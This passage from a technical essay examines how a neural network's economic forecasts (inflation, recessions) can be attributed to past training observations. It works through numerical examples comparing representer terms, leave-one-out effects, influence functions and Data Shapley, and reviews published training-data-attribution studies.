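Some of the mismatch may come from the reference, which, unlike the regression, doesn't correct for overlap between past cases. Even so, the result suggests that the weights contain information about circumstances but don't reliably rank individual cases, even when the fit is nearly perfect.

The electricity example also shows that reading only the top of the list can mislead. Yan and colleagues list three past cases that support the low bid over the medium one and three that oppose it. Together these six contribute −0.70, which favours the medium bid, although the network predicted the low one. The more than 13,000 remaining cases contribute 8.70.

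Negative weights are common in these networks and rare in the economic ones, although both use max{0, x}. One possible reason is averaging. If a quarter has a weight of 0.05 in one network and −0.03 in another, the average is 0.01 and the negative weight disappears. An ensemble's short position therefore can't be larger in size than the average short position of its members, and it can be much smaller. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues average 30 networks, so their near-zero short positions don't show that the individual networks satisfy the condition. A larger λ would also reduce the negative weights.

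Potjagailo suggested that the short position deserves more discussion because it could show how asymmetrically a model treats good and bad times. The individual networks' short positions would be more useful for this than the average.

### Which episode, but not why

Even if a large weight reflects similar circumstances, it doesn't show which circumstances are similar, as Potjagailo objected. The simplest of the recession models, for example, has one main input, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues explain that the model can distinguish past recessions only by how far short-term rates rose above long-term ones, so the recessions all contribute about equally or not at all. A chart of its weights might suggest that the present resembles 1974, 1981 and 2001, but in the model these years have only the interest-rate gap in common.

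With 1,732 inputs, the reason is much harder to find. For the sharp fall in GDP at the end of 2008, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues mention oil prices, consumer confidence and tight credit as conditions that recur in recessions. They support these sensible suggestions with research on past recessions but don't measure how much each input contributed to the weights. Someone who already knows the history can find a plausible link between almost any two crises.

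An explanation by inputs can help here, and it may be best to apply it to the weight instead of the forecast. With the network fixed, the total weight on 2008–09 depends on the current inputs, just as the forecast does. An analyst can therefore apply SHAP to this weight to find out which inputs make the present look like the financial crisis. The results can differ from those of an ordinary SHAP analysis, because an input may raise the forecast without affecting the weight on 2008–09.

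It is still difficult to divide credit among correlated inputs, so groups such as energy prices or credit conditions would be more informative than single series. The split also isn't unique, even in a linear model. In the three-observation example with λ = 1, observation 3 has a weight of 0.5. Splitting it by the features of the new case gives 0.5 to the first feature and nothing to the second. Splitting it by the features of the past case gives 0.75 and −0.25. Both splits sum to 0.5, so an analyst has to say which one a chart uses.

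### Would another network find the same parallels?

Two networks can make identical forecasts and still disagree about the past. Take the outcomes −2, −1 and 3 again, and suppose each case has the outcome itself as its first hidden feature and some other number as its second. The final-layer coefficients are 1 and 0, so the second feature has no effect on any forecast. Let its values be 1, −2 and 0 in the training data. The forecast for the new case is 2.8 in every row of the table, and the ridge penalty is zero:

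| Second feature of the new case | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2, −0.6, 0.6 |
| −2 | −0.8, 0.6, 0.6 |

The weight on the second case changes sign because of a feature that the network doesn't use. The weights still correctly measure how the forecast would respond if the past outcomes changed and only the final layer were refitted. As a measure of resemblance, though, they depend partly on chance during training.

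Andriopoulos and colleagues show that such accidents are possible whenever there is no penalty. In their simplified model, infinitely many sets of features then fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only in the parts that the final layer ignores. With a penalty and a single outcome, the solutions can differ only in the direction of the line, which doesn't affect the inner products, so the weights are the same in every solution. But the features have collapsed in this case, and the weights reflect only the outcomes. Agreement between networks is therefore reassuring only if the features haven't collapsed.

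There is little direct evidence on how much the weights vary between random seeds, which determine a network's starting coefficients. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments with five seeds, and the share of negative weights in the bidding task barely changed. But they did not compare the leading cases across seeds. They could not have done so in the controlled experiment, because each seed also generated a new set of cases.

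The cases with the largest weights kept changing during training, even after the regression had begun to match the network closely. After 500 passes through the data, the R² between the two sets of scores was 0.98, but only about 21 of the 30 cases with the largest weights were also in the top 30 at the end of training. After 1,000 passes, the R² was 0.999 and about 25 were the same. Some change was to be expected because the network was still improving, but the time at which training stops can clearly affect which cases appear most important.

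Averaging over 30 runs makes the weights for the economic networks more stable, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues don't report how much the weights differ between runs. If a quarter's weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 across independent networks, the average of 30 has a standard error of about 0.009. This error is small compared with the weight of over 0.2 on the first quarter of 2009, but it is about two thirds of the average weight in the same forecast, 0.014. The largest parallels might therefore reappear with a new set of seeds, while many of the smaller ones would not.

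A forecaster could show the range of the 30 networks' weights for each episode without extra training. Because the networks differ in both seed and training subsample, that range would reflect both. To isolate the effect of the seed, the forecaster would have to train several networks on the same subsample with different seeds.

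## How do the contributions differ from other measures of influence?

Several reasonable methods of dividing a forecast among past observations give different figures. The table compares five for the three-observation example, in which λ is 1 and the forecast is 3. All five hold the hidden features fixed.

| Measure | Formula | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
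| Outcome contribution | wᵢyᵢ | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Representer term | ⟨h, hᵢ⟩rᵢ/λ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out effect | wᵢrᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Influence function | wᵢrᵢ | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | Average over orders | 1.24 | −0.36 | 2.11 | 3 |

Here rᵢ is the residual (the outcome minus the model's fitted value), and sᵢ is the weight of an observation's outcome in its own fitted value.

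### Outcomes, errors and removals

The outcome contribution is how much the forecast would fall if the outcome were zero and nothing else changed. Since the forecast is wy, changing the third outcome from 5 to 0 lowers it by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the analyst has centred the outcomes, zero represents the historical average.

Representer terms use the representer values from the dual formula, rᵢ/λ. In the example, the fitted values are 1.5, 2.5 and 4, so the residuals are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, and these are also the representer values because λ is 1. Multiplying them by the inner products with the new case (2, 0 and 2) gives terms of 1, 0 and 2. The terms show which cases' remaining errors keep the penalty from shrinking the coefficients to zero.

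Observation 2 has a representer term of zero because it shares no features with the new case, but its outcome still affects the forecast. If that outcome were 0 instead of 4, the forecast would rise from 3 to 4. Observation 2's term would stay at zero, while observation 1's would fall from 1 to 0 and observation 3's would rise from 2 to 4.

The leave-one-out effect is the forecast with an observation minus the forecast without it. To derive it, let ỹ be the prediction for observation i from a model fitted without that observation. Adding the observation back with outcome ỹ would not change this model, because the model already fits that point perfectly. Removing the observation therefore has the same effect as changing its outcome from yᵢ to ỹ, which lowers the forecast by wᵢ(yᵢ − ỹ).

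The same change turns the observation's own fitted value ŷᵢ into ỹ, so

ỹ = ŷᵢ − sᵢ(yᵢ − ỹ)

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ gives yᵢ − ỹ = rᵢ + sᵢ(yᵢ − ỹ), and therefore yᵢ − ỹ = rᵢ/(1 − sᵢ). The leave-one-out effect is then

wᵢrᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)

The values of sᵢ in the example are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.5. For observation 1, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.5/0.625 = 0.6, and refitting without that observation lowers the forecast from 3 to 2.4. The three effects don't add up to 3 because each is the effect of removing one observation from the full dataset, and the other two can partly replace it.

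The measures differ much more when λ is small. With λ = 0.01, the forecast is 3.34 and the outcome contributions are 2.6, −2.6 and 3.3. The representer terms of observations 1 and 3 are 66.46 and −63.12, because the model can't fit all three points and the residuals are divided by 0.01. Observation 3 contributes 3.3, yet leaving it out would raise the forecast by 0.6. In a network with more features than training quarters, the representer terms need not grow this large, since the residuals can shrink along with λ.

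The comparison also depends on the intercept. If the model has an unpenalised intercept and λ is 1 again, the forecast is still 3. The contributions, measured from the average outcome of 3.67, are −1.25, −0.08 and 0.67, and the leave-one-out effects are −2, 0 and 1. The two measures now have the same sign for observations 1 and 3, but still differ in size. The charts for the inflation network also show contributions measured from the average, so those contributions are probably closer to leave-one-out effects than the first table suggests.

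### The effect through the features

Since retraining a whole network also changes the observation weights, the product rule gives the full effect of a small change in yᵢ on the forecast as

∂ŷ/∂yᵢ = wᵢ + Σₖ yₖ ∂wₖ/∂yᵢ

The decomposition reports only the first term.

The second term can be just as large. Take two past cases with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outcomes 1 and 2. A network with one hidden unit, no nonlinear function and no penalty can fit both exactly, and its hidden feature for each case is then proportional to the outcome. For a new case identical to the first, the forecast is 1:

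| Past case | Weight | Effect through the features | Full derivative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The decomposition attributes 80% of the forecast to the second case. But if an analyst changed the second outcome and retrained the whole network, the forecast would stay at 1, because the second input is zero in the new case. The example is extreme because the single feature has collapsed onto the outcome. The second term should be small in a network whose features depend little on any one outcome, but nobody seems to have published its size for an economic network.

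The full derivative of a forecast with respect to a training outcome can be calculated by differentiating through the training run step by step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) discusses methods that do this to find how the final coefficients respond when one case gets less weight, and the same approach works for a change in an outcome. These methods account for early stopping because they follow the actual run. The inflation network's training is short enough that one backward pass through a stored run could give the full derivative for every quarter, with the stopping time held fixed. However, the derivatives multiplied by the outcomes would not generally add up to the forecast.

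### Representer points

In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) used representer terms to explain image classifiers several years before anyone applied the dual formula to economic forecasts. Their theorem requires an L2 penalty on the final layer and requires training to have reached a stationary point, where the derivative of the loss is zero. It doesn't require a global minimum or squared error. The representer value is proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output for that training case, which for squared error is the residual again.

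When the network is already trained, "Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" fits a penalised copy of the final layer to the network's own outputs instead of the true labels. With squared error, the representer value would measure the gap between the network and its copy, and the actual outcome wouldn't appear in it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues regress the actual outcomes on the features, which makes more sense when the aim is to attribute forecasts to training outcomes.

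On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the copy's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original network's. In another test, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of cars and horses, which left a classifier only 55% accurate. A simulated user then checked the images in order of their representer values and corrected the wrong labels. This found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did and led to higher accuracy after retraining.

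In their most persuasive example, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative representer values for "antelope". These images showed antelopes alongside other animals, such as a zebra or an elephant, and were labelled as the other animal. The explanation identified a specific, fixable fault in the data. But all of the main experiments, and a preliminary one on film reviews, involve classification.

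### Influence functions and Data Shapley

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without removing anything. Suppose case i's squared error counts 1 − ε times instead of once. With fixed features, the forecast falls by exactly

εwᵢrᵢ/(1 − εsᵢ)

For a tiny ε, this is about εwᵢrᵢ. The influence function extends this linear approximation to ε = 1, which gives wᵢrᵢ and leaves out the division by 1 − sᵢ. In the example, it therefore gives only half of observation 3's leave-one-out effect.

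The error is much worse when a model nearly interpolates its data. If the only training observation has an outcome of 2 and an inner product with itself of 5, and λ = 0.01, removing it changes the forecast for an identical new case from 1.996 to 0. The influence function estimates an effect of only 0.004, because the residual is almost zero. This could be a problem for the inflation network, whose auxiliary regression may come close to interpolating. The leave-one-out formula needs only one more division, so there is no reason to use the approximation when the features are fixed.

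Influence functions are more useful for estimating effects on the whole network. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual derivation, which assumes a strictly convex loss with a single optimum. It combines the gradients for all coefficients with the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. The loss of a neural network doesn't meet this assumption, so in practice analysts use an approximate curvature matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, like the λ in ridge regression. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead treats the result of training as a distribution over networks, because each random seed can produce a different one.

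Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, averages the effect of adding an observation over all possible orders of the data. In the example, observation 3 raises the forecast by 3.33 if it comes first, by 1.6 if it follows only observation 1, by 2.4 if it follows only observation 2, and by 1 if it comes last. The first and last cases each make up a third of the orders, and the other two a sixth each, so the average is 2.11. The values always add up to the forecast because the effects add up to it in every order.

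The original method values data by how much they improve a model's performance, whereas the figures in the table come from applying the same averaging to the forecast itself. For example, the 2009 quarter could have pulled the inflation forecast for late 2020 strongly downwards, which would count as harm under a performance measure for that date because inflation turned out high. An exact calculation is impractical because 235 quarters have far too many subsets, even with fixed features, when each subset needs only a small regression.

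### Crediting every layer

The sum over past training inputs that Irie and colleagues use is available for every linear layer. In the final layer, it adds up the errors during training instead of the errors that remain at the end. If gradient descent in the three-observation example starts from zero and stops when the forecast reaches 3, the terms are 0.83, 0 and 2.17. The final coefficients differ slightly from the ridge solution, so this is a different model with the same forecast, but the terms from its training history also add up exactly to that forecast.

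To test this on images of handwritten digits, Irie and colleagues recorded 384,000 training inputs per layer. They compared each test image with the recorded inputs and added up the similarities for each digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched its answer 60% of the time and the true digit only 21%, so the similarities contain some information about why the network was wrong.

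In another experiment, training the network on digits and then on pictures of clothes reduced its accuracy on digits from 97% to 45%, although all the digit images were still terms in the sum. In one case, the network classified a handwritten "1" as a "3" because the image resembled dresses, which had the same output number as "3". A large weight in a hidden layer can therefore reveal interference caused by the order of training.

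However, each layer has its own list of similarities, and each list explains only that layer's output. Adding the lists wouldn't give the forecast. Irie and colleagues also left the error signals out of their analysis, so their charts show which past inputs are similar to a layer's current input but not whether those past inputs raise or lower the output.

### Can axioms settle the choice?

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, tried to narrow down the options by listing properties that a good explanation should have. For example, if a training case has no effect on its own prediction, it should have no effect on any other. They prove that their conditions lead to one form:

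αᵢ × K(xᵢ, x)

Representer terms and outcome contributions are both products of two factors: one that depends only on the training case, and a similarity between that case and the new one. For outcome contributions, the first factor is the outcome yᵢ, and the similarity includes the correction by (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹. Replacing yᵢ with the residual rᵢ gives the influence function, and replacing it with rᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) gives the leave-one-out effect.

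Tsai and colleagues also want the terms to add up to the prediction. This rules out influence functions and leave-one-out effects, but not outcome contributions or representer terms. Choosing between those two requires deciding whether to credit a past outcome or the model's remaining error on it.

### What the last layer misses

The strongest criticism of last-layer methods comes from research on language models. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) tested each method by removing the training examples it ranked highest and checking whether the prediction changed. They fine-tuned a small version of the language model BERT on 50,000 comments, some of them toxic, and chose 40 test comments. For each test comment, they removed between 10 and 100 of the examples that the method ranked as most supportive of the correct answer, and retrained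 the model ten times for each number removed.

The predicted probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.01 on average with rankings from three last-layer methods, including representer points, and by 0.10 with a method based on the first layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word. On news articles, the falls were about 0.02 and 0.17. The gap was smaller for another language model, RoBERTa, with falls of 0.01 or less for the last-layer methods and 0.03 for the first-layer method.

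That paper's explanation is a "cancellation effect". Many examples share features in the last layer, so their gradients there are similar, and large positive and negative influences cancel out. In a small news classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last.

Tsai and colleagues tested networks on images as well as text, reducing each dataset to two classes with about 6,000 training cases each. They removed up to 10% of the training data, starting with the cases that a method ranked as most harmful to a prediction, and retrained. The table shows the average rise in the prediction score, so higher is better:

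| Task | Random removal | Representer points | Last layer, errors summed over training | All layers, errors summed over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −0.50 | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Small photographs | 0.14 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 |
| Toxic comments | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| News articles | 0.19 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 |

Using all the layers clearly helped on photographs and comments, helped less on news, and hardly helped on digits. On every task except photographs, the larger gain came from summing the errors over training instead of using the errors of a copy fitted at the end. So the poor results for representer points are only partly due to using the last layer alone.

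In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the claim about the first layer. They added wrong labels to eight language datasets and fine-tuned four models of up to seven billion parameters. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores and retrained with ten seeds. Early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results. When they averaged the scores, the output layer was generally the worst, and for the largest model it was 10 to 15% behind the best layers.

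But choosing which training examples to remove by a vote across validation examples, instead of by averaging, raised one output-layer method from twelfth place to joint first for that model, so the last layer may contain more information than averaging captures. The cancellation measure also had little relationship to accuracy after retraining, so cancellation is probably not the main reason for the last layer's weak results. For one model, no method beat removing examples at random.

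These results are hard to apply to economic forecasts, because none of the tests measured how much a numerical forecast would change. One of Vitel and Chhabra's datasets contains ratings of how similar two sentences are. Predicting such ratings is usually a regression task, but they too score it by accuracy. The tests also examine the effect of removing training observations, whereas an observation weight measures the response to a changed outcome.

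### Tests that retrain the whole network

Two of the tests by Wang and colleagues come closest to the inflation network because they use small feed-forward networks for regression, on data about concrete and Parkinson's disease. They retrained networks on 100 random halves of the training data, repeating this with several seeds. For each of 100 test cases, they added up the influence scores of the training cases in each half and compared the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the actual results from retraining.

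Across many of the tasks, including classification, the rank correlation was about 0.5 for an improved influence function, and often 0.6 after averaging the scores from several networks. The method therefore predicts the results of retraining much better than chance but still misses a lot. The regression tests measured absolute error, so a half that raised a forecast could look the same as one that lowered it. The methods used gradients from the whole network, so the tests don't show how well a last-layer method would have done. Neither dataset involves forecasting from a historical sequence like the quarters since 1961.

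Removing one case at a time would be a more direct test, but the effect is often smaller than the variation between training runs. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for simulated robots, therefore removes random sets of 4,096 records. *LoRIF* (2026) removes single examples from the training data of a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, it trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each leave out one example, or 2,550 runs in total. Models with the same seed share their starting coefficients and batches, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

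This design would suit the inflation network well if researchers tested the weights by altering a past outcome instead of removing the quarter. Altering all the outcomes of an episode, such as 2008–09, would give a stronger signal. The results might be better than for images or text, since *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that all the methods it compared improved when the set of training images under study was smaller. But no published test has compared the observation weights of an economic network with full retraining.

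### Describing a model or predicting a new one

A defender of the contributions can reply that they describe how the existing network turns past outcomes into a forecast, given the features it has learned, and were never meant to predict the effect of retraining. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that the work on Data Shapley is concerned with model performance rather than interpretability as such. A central bank, for example, has to explain the forecast it published, not what a network trained on other data would have forecast.

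I think this reply is right about the algebra, and it also answers a standard complaint, made in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, that comparing cases by their last hidden layer has no connection to what would happen if the data were different. The complaint holds for plain similarity, but an observation weight gives the exact response of the ridge forecast to a changed outcome when the features stay fixed.

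The contributions support statements such as "this forecast gives 2009 a large weight", but not "without 2009, the forecast would have been higher", which is a claim about a different model, one trained without 2009.

The distinction matters when analysts correct a forecast by subtracting contributions they find implausible, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest for 2020. In the three-observation example with an intercept, subtracting observation 1's contribution raises the forecast from 3 to 4.25, which is what the forecast would have been if that observation's outcome had been average. Refitting the final layer without the observation raises the forecast to 5, and retraining the whole network could give a different figure again. An analyst who thinks a quarter in 2009 is a bad guide to 2020 probably wants a forecast made without that quarter, and should therefore use the leave-one-out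 effect or retrain without the quarter instead of subtracting its contribution.
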